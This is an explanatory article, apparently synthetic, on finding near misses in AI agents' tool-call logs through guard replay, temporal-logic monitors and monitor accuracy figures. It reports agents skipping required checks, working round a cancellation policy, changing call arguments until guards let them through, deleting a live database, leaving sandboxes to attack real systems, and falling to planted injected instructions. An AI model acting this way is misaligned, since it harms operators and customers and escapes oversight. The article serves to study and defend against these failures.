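# Detecting hazardous action sequences in logged tool calls of AI agents that caused no harm

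## What makes a harmless run hazardous?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of functions it may use, such as a database lookup or a payment service. It writes a request to one of them, a program outside the model executes the request, and the result goes into the model's input before it writes the next request. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead. A tool call is one request with its arguments and result, and a trace is the logged events of one run in recorded order. A harmless run is hazardous if the agent acted in a way that would have done damage had some fact, delay or order of events been different.

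Mutating tool calls change the outside world, for example by moving money or deleting a file, while other calls only read data. A mistake usually causes damage through a mutating call, and the check that would have prevented the damage is usually a read.

In an invented trace, a customer tells an airline's AI agent that she booked a flight this morning and wants to cancel it. The airline gives full refunds within 24 hours of booking and none after that.

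| No. | Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | find_customer(email) | customer C-118, active booking B-742 |
| 2 | 14:02:31 | get_refund_rules() | full refund within 24 hours of booking |
| 3 | 14:03:05 | cancel_booking(B-742) | cancelled, fare paid: 312 euros |
| 4 | 14:03:09 | issue_refund(B-742, 312) | refund sent |
| 5 | 14:03:12 | send_email(C-118) | delivered |

Calls 3, 4 and 5 are mutating. The agent never opened the booking record, which holds the date of purchase, and instead took the customer's word for it. She did book that morning, so the airline owed her the money and nobody lost anything. The example follows one in *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), which reports that agents skipped this same lookup in benchmark runs.

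### Harm, hazard and rule violation

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes actual from potential harm. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as damage to property, so a refund the airline did not owe would count as harm. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and the paper counts near misses as hazards.

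In log analysis, a hazardous sequence is a series of actions that would have caused harm under conditions that could realistically have held. A near miss is a run that contained a hazardous sequence but ended without harm.

Whether a run broke a written rule is a separate question from whether it was hazardous. An agent that addresses customers by first name, against company style, endangers nobody. But an agent that misreads the unit of a token amount may send a large sum to a stranger without breaking any rule. Written rules are still useful to a log reviewer because many of them exist to prevent harm, but a list of violations will include trivial ones and omit hazards that nobody foresaw.

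Process and outcome can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | The agent looks up the date, finds that the customer booked this morning, and cancels. | The agent looks up the date, the database holds a wrong one, and the airline pays a refund it did not owe. |
| **Unsound process** | The agent skips the lookup and the customer happens to be right: a near miss. | The agent skips the lookup, the customer booked last week, and the airline pays a refund it did not owe. |

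Much depends on how "realistically" is interpreted. Customers misremember dates, and some lie to get a refund, so an agent that trusts them will sooner or later pay out wrongly. A corrupt booking database is also possible, but if that counts as realistic, no process is sound and every cancellation is a near miss. The OECD's "plausibly" is open to interpretation in the same way. Someone who knows the business has to decide which conditions are realistic before a monitor (a program that reads a trace and either raises an alarm or doesn't) can apply the definition, and two competent people may decide differently.

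For a single suspected hazard there is an experimental test. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuild reported accidents offline in two versions that differ only in the condition the report blames. For a given model they then estimate

Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

One of the replications is based on Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to repair a search function, and the project's test suite recreates a table in the database that the live site uses. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as most programmers would, wipes 1,206 live records. About half of the sessions ended this way. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database, and the live records stayed intact in all 15 sessions. Across all the replications,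 five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Anyone who saw only the control sessions would have thought these agents nearly faultless. However, the method requires a known accident with an identified cause, which a reviewer of harmless runs doesn't have.

### Why nothing happened

In the booking example, the customer was right about the date of purchase, but the agent cancelled the booking without checking it. The only evidence of this in the log is that no call before the cancellation returned the date. To notice the missing lookup, a reviewer must know that the airline's policy required it. The log also doesn't show whether the customer was right, so someone has to query the booking database afterwards.

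A run can also end well because events happened to occur in a safe order. Suppose an agent starts a backup that runs in the background and then deletes the original folder, and the backup finishes two seconds before the deletion. A reviewer needs to know when each operation started and finished, which many logs do not record separately, and whether anything forced the order, such as a call that waited for the backup to complete. If no such call appears, the safe order was luck, and the user would have lost the folder if the disk had been slower.

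Sometimes a safeguard stops the last step, as when a permission system refuses a deletion or a human reviewer declines a payment. The blocked call or error message in the log is then direct evidence, provided that the operator keeps such entries and the analyst counts them. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within company policy, leaves out blocked attempts and tool errors and computes its near-miss rate over mutating calls that succeeded. This is reasonable for measuring lucky outcomes, but it means that analysts need to search separately for runs in which a safeguard prevented harm. They should also interpret these runs differently, because the agent attempted something dangerous and the safeguard worked, whereas only chance prevented harm in the booking example.

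Finally, the environment may have been a simulation. The records that agents wiped in the Replit replication were synthetic. The tool calls can be identical to those in a real run, so the evidence of a simulation has to come from the server's address, the credentials used, or a log tag that marks a test. A tag records only what the operator intended, and the agents may still reach real systems. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation in sandboxes that it meant to isolate, but about 700 of its agents joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

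### What a score of the final state leaves out

Most agent benchmarks would give the booking run full marks. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, compares the database at the end of the run with the one that a correct run would leave. Its designers wrote each task so that only one final database is possible, which allows runs to be scored quickly and objectively, without relying on human judgement. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, notes that τ-bench can also check individual actions, but that most tasks exclude these checks from the main reward and researchers usually report only the final-state score.

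A call that only reads data leaves the database unchanged, so comparing databases cannot show that the agent skipped it. The omission affects the score only when the missing information would have changed the agent's decision. A benchmark can catch the omission by adding a second task in which the customer gives a false date, and some tasks do include traps of this kind. Logs from real deployments have no such second task.

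*Soteria* (2026), a paper on enforcing formal rules on agents' plans, describes a case from the benchmark τ²-bench in which a simulated customer asked an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent never checked whether any part of the journey had already been flown. It also upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit, and then cancelled both. The evaluator gave full credit because cancellation was the expected action. Over 50 airline tasks, the unguarded agent violated the paper's rules 29 times.

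In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a language model to mark breaches of procedure in the τ-bench transcripts of three agents. Depending on the agent and domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one breach. The six criteria include whether the agent answered every question and described the policy correctly, so these figures are far from a count of hazardous sequences. In the airline domain, actions against policy made up 35.1% of the breaches by the agent built on GPT-5. Even at 27%, a benchmark success rate cannot be used as a measure of safety.

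### Where near misses get recorded

An accident requires both an unsound process and bad luck. The unsound process usually occurs without the bad luck, so an airline that learned only from crashes would learn slowly, and people would die in the meantime. Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations therefore collect near misses as well as accidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes. Aviation investigators sort causes into four levels, from the organisation's practices down to the unsafe act. Nuclear safety analysts use precursor analysis to estimate how close an event came to an accident.

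Agents have nothing comparable in public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed collection so far. It contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Harm is marked as realized only when a real party suffered a consequence, and as demonstrated when someone only proved that an attack works. In 336 records, a generative system was involved and the agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

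That share reflects how events reach the public, so it does not measure the chance that an agent's error does damage, as Kumar and colleagues warn. Security disclosures and research demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records but include only 5 cases of realized harm. The other 202 records are attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved harm. When the researchers removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the 24% rose to 40%. NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system, which they take as a model, has a similar warning that the reports cannot give the total frequency of events. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they declare.

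The registry holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, and only five of them were harmless. Agents probably have many more near misses than this, but failures that harm no one seldom get into the news. The gap matters because most of the known harm comes from failures without an attacker. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them had no attacker.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, is better placed to find harmless runs because it can read its own transcripts. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 18 of them from METR's own capability evaluations. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all, though this covers only the cases somebody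 found. The booking agent would not appear in such a list, since it was trying to do what the customer asked.

That leaves the operator's own logs, which Ezell and colleagues argue should be analysed. They group the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, the standing instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information supplied) and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooked, misunderstood, misjudged or mishandled something. User prompts and retrieved web pages help identify contextual factors, logs of the connecting code help identify system factors, and the model's written reasoning and actions help identify all three kinds of cause. In the booking run, a line of reasoning such as "she booked today, so the 24-hour rule applies" would suggest that the agent knew the rule and saw no need to check the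 date. It would not prove this, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

Public incident databases contain almost no logs of hazardous runs that caused no harm, because they draw on news stories and voluntary reports. Operators have these logs but don't keep them for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Logs of a near miss aren't kept longer, because nobody has noticed anything wrong. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or would be more severe, such as when agents handle money, even if no one has reported a problem.

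### Counting a monitor's errors

Four measures describe how well a monitor does:

- The detection rate is the share of hazardous runs on which it raises an alarm.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound runs on which it raises one.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right.
- Prevalence is the share of all runs that are hazardous. It describes the runs and not the monitor.

Wang and colleagues publish counts from which all four can be calculated. Their monitor, a language model combined with automatic checks, reviewed rebuilt incidents for faults before any test began. It reviewed builds rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same.

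| | Rejected (alarm) | Passed (silence) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty builds** | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Sound builds** | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| **Total** | 19 | 7 | 26 |

The detection rate is 8 out of 8, or 100%, and the false alarm rate is 11 out of 18, or 61%. Precision is 8 out of 19, or 42%, so more than half of the reviewer's alarms were false. Prevalence is 8 out of 26, or 31%. If faults were rarer, precision would be even lower at the same detection and false alarm rates. Because the detection rate is based on only eight cases, its standard 95% interval is wide, from about 68% to 100%.

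Here a Claude coding agent decided which builds were faulty, so the table's counts compare one model's judgement with another's. Labelling harmless runs is difficult in general, because no accident occurred to show which ones were hazardous, and somebody has to read the traces. Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline runs that their language-model judge had flagged as successes with violations, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. This measures the judge's precision, but measuring its detection rate would also require reading the runs it did not flag.

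## How can a skipped check be found when the result was right?

A skipped check leaves no entry in the log, so a program needs a list of the checks each mutating call requires to detect skipped ones. Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM Research took this list from ToolGuard, which their group had built to turn a company's written policy into small programs that approve or block an agent's tool calls while it works. Each program must look up certain facts before deciding, and the agent needs the same facts to decide properly. If the agent acted without looking them up, it relied on a guess or on the customer's word.

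### From policy text to guard code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, in which a language model first reads the policy document and sorts its rules by the tool they govern. For example, for the tool that cancels reservations, the model picks out the rule that customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, copies the supporting sentences, and writes example requests that follow the rule and others that break it. It sets aside any rule that a program couldn't check before the call.

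A model then writes a Python function, called a guard, for each rule. The model turns the examples into tests and rewrites the guard until the guard passes them or the model runs out of attempts. A guard may use the arguments of the proposed call, the conversation so far, and any read-only tool. The guard for the 24-hour rule takes the reservation number, fetches the reservation, and compares the booking time with the current time.

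Both stages make mistakes. On the airline policy of τ-bench, GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that the researchers had assigned to the tools by hand, and 88% of the passages it selected were right. It did worse when they added irrelevant rules like those a real company's handbook might contain. The best guards passed 82% of 61 handwritten tests when people had sorted the rules, and 75% when a model had done the sorting too.

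### Replaying a guard on a finished trace

In live use, a guard runs just before the tool call. To analyse a log, Rabinovich and colleagues run it afterwards:

1. Find the mutating calls in the trace.
2. For each one, run the tool's guards with the arguments the agent used.
3. Whenever a guard calls a lookup, search the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup or for another that supplies the same information.
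4. If the search finds neither, mark the mutating call as a near miss.

Step 3 has to allow for equivalent lookups because an agent can often learn the same fact in more than one way. For example, it can confirm that a flight is available by checking the flight's status or by searching for all available flights on the route.

The definition can be written formally. Let *m* be a mutating call, L(*m*) the lookups that its guards make, and E(*r*) the set of lookups that supply the same information as lookup *r*, including *r* itself. Then

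NM(*m*) is true if and only if, for some *r* in L(*m*), no member of E(*r*) comes before *m* in the trace.

In the study, a run is a near miss if NM is true for at least one of its mutating calls and the final database is still correct. If the database is wrong, the run is an ordinary failure.

In the booking example, *m* is cancel_booking(B-742). The guard for the 24-hour rule depends on the date of purchase, so L(*m*) contains a lookup such as get_booking(B-742). E(*r*) might also contain a tool that lists all of a customer's bookings with their dates. The only two calls before the cancellation were find_customer, which returned the booking number but not the date, and get_refund_rules, which returned the rule but no booking. Neither belongs to E(*r*), so NM(*m*) is true. A guard on issue_refund would depend on the same date and would mark call 4 as well. The customer said she booked this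 morning, but only tool results count. The airline did owe her the refund, so the run is a near miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues tried two ways of searching the trace. In one, a language model reads the earlier tool results and tries to reconstruct what the missing lookup would have returned. It is instructed to ignore what the user said and to combine fragments from several results if needed. In the other, a language model writes a search function for each lookup in advance, which then runs on every trace. A programmer can inspect and correct the function, but the model's instructions limit the function to one earlier result at a time, so it may flag an agent that pieced the answer together from two lookups.

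Both sets of instructions accept incomplete records, so a detector that treats any non-empty record as proof of a check can miss a skipped one. In the booking run, the find_customer result supplies the booking number but not the date, so the record could be filled in with the date left blank. The detector would pass this run, although the date is the only thing the agent needed.

### How often agents skipped a check

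The study used a corrected version of the airline tasks in τ²-bench. Six agents attempted each of the 50 tasks four times, for 200 runs per agent, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. The near-miss counts below were calculated from the published rates. An open violation is a policy breach that a guard detects directly.

| Agent | Runs with a mutating call | Near misses | Share of all 200 runs | Share of runs with a mutating call | Open violation rate |
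|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17 | 8.5% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 7.0% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 6.0% | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 7.0% | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 4.0% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 12 | 6.1% | 8.4% | 20.7% |

For most of the agents, the near-miss rate roughly doubles when only runs with a mutating call are counted. About half of their runs changed nothing, often because the right response was to refuse, and such runs can't be near misses under this definition. When planning a review, a reviewer can use the rate across all runs to estimate how many near misses 200 logs will contain. The rate among runs with a mutating call shows how often an agent skips the check when it makes a change.

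Neither share measures how often runs with a correct result skipped a check, because both denominators include runs that ended wrongly. Excluding those runs makes the largest difference for Qwen2.5-72B. It made mutating calls in 144 of its 200 runs, but only about 78 of the 200 ended with the right database. Its 12 near misses are therefore at least 15% of its correct runs with a mutating call, not 8.4%. The other agents' shares would rise too, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much. Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution with the Qwen figure because the agent made so many changes it shouldn't have made.

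Of the six agents, GPT-5 chat had the lowest rate of open violations and the highest rate of near misses. The researchers saw no clear relation between the two rates, though six agents are too few to rule out a moderate one. A low rate of open violations therefore doesn't show that an agent rarely skips checks.

Most near misses occurred when agents changed a customer's flights, and the lookup they skipped most often was the one that reports whether the new flight is available. The researchers had added this lookup and one other to the benchmark so that agents could make every check, and the rate might have been different with different tools. Skipping the availability lookup may also matter less than its frequency suggests. The metric treats it the same as failing to check the date of purchase, which can lose the airline money, but skipping the availability lookup is harmless if the airline's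 system blocks bookings on unavailable flights anyway.

### How accurate the detector was

One of the researchers read about 400 runs, half by Claude Sonnet 4 and half by Kimi K2.5, and judged 7% of each agent's runs, or about 14, to be near misses. The researchers then compared the results of four detectors with these labels to measure accuracy. Recall is the study's term for the detection rate.

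| Search method | Model that wrote the code or read the trace | Detection rate (Claude runs / Kimi runs) | Precision (Claude runs / Kimi runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search function written in advance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Search function written in advance | GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| Model reads each trace | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.71 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
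| Model reads each trace | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.74 |

The functions written by GPT-5.1-Codex caught every near miss but often failed to find a lookup that was in the trace. On the Claude runs they raised about 34 alarms, of which 20 were false. Only about 11% of the 186 sound runs triggered a false alarm, but near misses were so rare that false alarms outnumbered correct ones. An operator who relied on this code would have estimated the near-miss rate at 17% to 20%, compared with the annotator's 7%.

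The other generator's perfect score is based on only 14 near misses, so the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 78% to 100%. The researchers also chose this generator because it did best on the annotated runs, and they didn't test it on new ones before using it for the main results. Four of the six agents contributed no runs to the accuracy test. Only one person annotated the runs, so the rate of disagreement between annotators is unknown.

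### What counts as a check

Even a detector that always matched the annotator's labels would only show that its code applies the definition correctly. The definition depends only on whether a lookup came before the mutating call, not on how long before or what the agent did with the result.

Suppose an agent looks up the free seats on a flight, talks to the customer for 20 minutes, and then books. The lookup came first, so the booking counts as informed, although the last seat may have been taken in the meantime. To catch this, a rule must limit the age of the lookup or require evidence that the record hasn't changed. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose temporal logic rules can include such a time limit. The IBM method catches outdated information only when the policy requires a fresher source. For instance, it flagged agents that relied on the payment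 method in the original reservation without opening the customer's profile to check whether that method was still valid.

An agent can also make the lookup and ignore the result. If it opens the booking record, reads that the customer booked last week, and cancels anyway, the cancellation still counts as informed under the definition. This has little effect on the analysis, because the final database will be wrong and the benchmark will score the run as a failure. An agent that misreads the record but happens to make the right decision is a harder case. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined, GPT-5 reported retrieved data accurately 99% of the time and Mistral Large 3 only 45%. A lookup by Mistral Large 3 is therefore weaker evidence of a real check than the same lookup by GPT-5.

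Faulty guard code can cause both false alarms and misses. If a guard contains a needless lookup, the detector flags every agent that sensibly skips it. If the model that sorted the policy overlooked a rule, no guard contains the lookup that the rule requires, and the detector misses agents that skip it. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran ToolGuard live in the airline tasks as a rival to their own guard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 58% of the tasks in all four attempts with ToolGuard, compared with 72% without it, because the guards blocked legitimate changes. Blocking a legitimate call is a different mistake from requiring a needless lookup, but it shows that the code can misstate the policy.

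Many requirements don't involve lookups. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy as depending on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, the customer must explicitly confirm a booking before the agent makes it. Rabinovich and colleagues leave confirmations out of their study, so an agent that looked up everything and then cancelled without asking would pass their check. Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among the inputs to a guard, but Kang and colleagues report that the guards they used couldn't read it.

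The method also needs a mutating call to start the replay. *PolicyGuide*, a later paper by Kang and colleagues, points to telephone support, where an agent diagnoses a fault, tells the customer what to change on their phone, and then checks that the change worked. An agent that skips the diagnosis may never make a mutating call itself. In the telephone support policy, 54% of the requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

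### Newer agents and the effect of a guard

Kang and colleagues also measured skipped checks in three agents, two of them (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) built on newer models than any in the IBM study. In the 26 airline tasks that require a change, GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 33.8% of the mutating calls it executed, Gemini 2.5 Pro before 18.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before 14.7%. These are shares of calls, while the IBM figures are shares of runs that also had to end correctly, so comparing them can't establish whether agents have become more careful. The omission did persist in models released in March 2026.

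In the same experiment, agents skipped more lookups with ToolGuard switched on than without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 14.7% to 35.5%. Kang and colleagues think that when ToolGuard blocked a call, agents kept changing its arguments until it passed. But ToolGuard also makes 7 to 10 lookups of its own per run, and these don't appear in the trace. If the guard has already compared the purchase date with the 24-hour rule, it matters much less that the agent didn't. An analyst who doesn't know which guards were running could mistake a protected run for a near miss.

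### Unsafe runs that delivered the work

Studies with broader definitions, such as the one by Cao and colleagues, find more hidden violations, but many of the extra ones are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned full marks, but the model's most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

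An agent can also commit serious violations and still produce a correct result. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle office work with files, web pages and messages. Each of the 328 cases contained a planted attack, such as a malicious instruction inside an uploaded document. Five models attempted every case once in each of four agent programs, for a total of 6,560 runs. One checker examined the finished work, and another searched the tool calls, files and service records for unsafe acts specified in advance. All credentials and targets were synthetic or under the researchers' control.

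Completing the task did not indicate that a run was safe. The second checker found unsafe acts in 4,461 runs (68%), and the agent still completed the task in 4,344 of these (97%). The completion rate was about 86% for the remaining runs, some of which had broken down or left too few records to judge.

In 818 of the unsafe runs, the agent left no evidence of trouble at the stage where it delivered its result. It completed the task in 810 of these, about a fifth of all the unsafe runs that completed the task. The other four fifths left some evidence at delivery. In 649 of the 810, the evidence was in tool calls, contact with outside services or changes to stored data, which a reviewer could find in the log but not in the finished document. A rule-based program assigned the evidence to stages, and Zhou and colleagues caution that no blinded human review has validated its assignments. Every case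 contained an attack, so the 68% doesn't estimate how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work.

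## How do rules about the order of tool calls find hazards?

The search for skipped lookups covers one kind of requirement, that an agent must read a certain record before it changes something. Other requirements concern approvals, known recipients or the time since an earlier event, and a reviewer can write them as rules about the calls in a trace.

The simplest rules apply to one call at a time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules with three parts: a trigger, a condition and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The rule lets the payment to the son through but requires confirmation for a payment to a new colleague also called Bob. A program can apply the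 same rule to a log by raising an alarm wherever the trigger and the condition both hold.

Such a rule fails when the danger lies in what came before the call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which a banking agent made the same three calls: it read the inbox, fetched past transactions and sent money. In one run, the inbox held a supplier's invoice, and the agent paid an account that appeared among the past transactions. In the other, an attacker's email asked for "the March difference", and the agent paid an account that appeared only in that email. The two payments look alike because an account number doesn't show whether it belongs to an attacker. A program can tell them apart only by checking whether the account appeared among the past transactions.

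### Rules about the past

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. Two of them are enough for many rules about logs: □ means "at every event in the trace", and ◆ means "at this event or some earlier one". The requirement that every destructive call on an object x needs an earlier approval of x then becomes

□ ∀x (destructive(x) → ◆ approved(x)),

where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". A monitor raises an alarm at any event where destructive(x) is true and ◆ approved(x) is false.

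The variable x ties the approval to the object. Without it, a user's permission to delete a draft would also cover the payroll file. To check the rule, a program only has to remember which objects have an approval. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, turn temporal rules into finite automata, which are small machines that keep this kind of memory. The same automaton can block a running agent's calls or evaluate a finished trace.

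Some rules are about what must happen later, such as the example in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. While the agent is still working, nobody can tell whether it will break this rule, because it may still add the citation. Once the trace is complete, the answer is definite. Rules about the past don't have this problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that live checking and replay give the same result for any rule whose violations become final at some point in the trace, provided that the rule's assumptions about the environment hold. An operator can therefore run a new blocking rule over last month's logs to find the calls it would have stopped.

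The assumptions help to assign blame. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service doesn't supply valid authorisations, the checker records a fault in the environment instead of a violation by the agent. In the same way, a reviewer could distinguish an agent that never looked up a booking date from one that looked it up in a corrupt database.

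A rule can also depend on the result of an earlier call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench run in which a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, but the agent opened the order immediately and disclosed its details. The paper's rule requires an earlier customer lookup that returned the order's owner. An agent that looked up the customer, received "user not found" and carried on would also break the rule.

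Opening an order changes nothing in the database, so a method that starts from mutating calls can't find this hazard. If the customer was who she claimed to be, the disclosure harmed nobody and the run was a near miss. If an old log doesn't show who owned the order, the reviewer needs the shop's database as it stood at the time to check the rule.

### A time window, worked by hand

Approvals and lookups go out of date. Metric temporal logic handles this by attaching a time window to an operator, so that ◆[0,24] means "at some point in the last 24 hours". A rule that nobody may export a record without recent consent is

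□ ∀x (export(x) → ◆[0,24] consent(x)).

Kekatos and colleagues test it on a log of five events, all of which concern record 1:

| Hour | Event | Most recent consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent(1) | hour 0 | no export, so the rule holds |
| 12 | export(1) | 12 hours old | holds |
| 48 | export(1) | 48 hours old | violated: alarm |
| 50 | consent(1) | hour 50 | no export, so the rule holds |
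| 60 | export(1) | 10 hours old | holds |

The three exports are identical calls, and the second violates the rule only because the consent had expired. Without the window, the consent at hour 0 would count forever, and no export would violate the rule. If the last event had been export(2), the monitor would also have raised an alarm there, because nobody had consented to the export of record 2. A shorter window on lookups would catch the agent that checked the free seats 20 minutes before booking.

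Some rules require counting, such as a rule that allows at most two adjustments of a device within six hours. Basic past-time logic can't do this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, recommends a metric logic with variables and aggregation for such rules. When several agents work at once, their events may also have no single order. For this case, *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) proposes operators over each agent's visible causal history.

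### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote the log in the example themselves, so it only demonstrates what the logic can express. To find out what rules catch in recorded traces, they took three published collections of agent runs and checked them without running any agent again:

- AgentDojo contains tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. In the attacked runs, text planted in the material the agent reads tries to make it do something else.
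- STAC contains 483 attack chains, in which calls that look harmless one by one lead up to a harmful last step.
- R-Judge contains 571 records that people labelled as safe or unsafe.

They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action. A program sorted the recorded calls into these types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool names, and recognised approvals by words such as "confirm" and "approve". It discarded calls that matched none of the words. For STAC, they then passed the events and the rules to MonPoly, an existing program that reads a log with timestamps and reports every event that violates a rule. Two other monitors gave the same result, which makes a programming error unlikely but doesn't test whether the rules are any good.

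The table gives the results for AgentDojo runs by an agent built on GPT-4o. A benign run is one without a planted instruction.

| Action that needs an earlier approval | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or cancelling | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Switching off a protection | 0% | 0% |
| Moving money | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating or reconfiguring something | 16.2% | 6.5% |
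| Any of the five | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, with a 95% interval of 22.0% to 37.8%). Across 22 models, they flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could select runs for a person to read but would interrupt too much legitimate work if they blocked calls.

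A run counts as detected if any rule fires anywhere in it. In 1,012 of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call. Some of these alarms may have concerned the user's own task rather than the attack, so a reviewer should read the whole trace, not only the flagged call.

The benign rate isn't quite a false alarm rate either. "Benign" means only that nobody attacked the agent, and the study didn't examine how carefully the agent worked in those runs. If an agent paid a bill without asking and happened to get the amount right, an alarm would count against the monitor even though the run may have been a near miss.

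On STAC, the rules flagged 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Most of the chains they missed ended in an action outside the five types, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter. On R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records are harmful because of what the agent wrote, such as private information or bad advice, which rules about the order of calls can't detect.

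### Why the rules flagged types of action

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore true at every event, and a rule such as

destructive(x) and not ◆ approved(x)

reduces to destructive(x). A list of forbidden words in tool names would have given the same verdicts. Detection and benign alarms then rise and fall together, because legitimate work also involves sending emails and moving money. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 benign runs. In the travel tasks, where agents seldom moved money or sent anything out, they flagged 16.5% of the attacks and 11.1% of the benign runs.

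Sorting tools by name also introduces errors. The first version of the program treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because "slack" contains the same letters, each call to invite_user_to_slack or remove_user_from_slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in the run. Another pattern, "transaction", matched tools that only list past transactions. Correcting both errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

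A rule can match a log correctly and still give a misleading result. In one STAC chain, the agent called a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deleted something. The tool's name satisfied the rule, so the monitor raised no alert, but a name alone can't establish that a person agreed.

With human-assigned labels for 54 of the tools, detection rose to 79.9%, but the share of benign runs flagged also rose, to 43.9%. Sorting the tools more accurately finds more risky actions in both groups of runs, but it can't tell whether an action was approved when the log contains no approvals.

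### Requiring a known payee

The logs did contain some information about recipients, so Kekatos and colleagues tried a more specific rule for payments:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)).

A payee is known if the account appeared earlier in the trace in a structured sender or recipient field. An account number in the text of an email doesn't count. Under a similar rule for the office tasks, an email may go only to an address that an earlier tool result listed as a contact or participant.

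| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: moving money without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office: sending data out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
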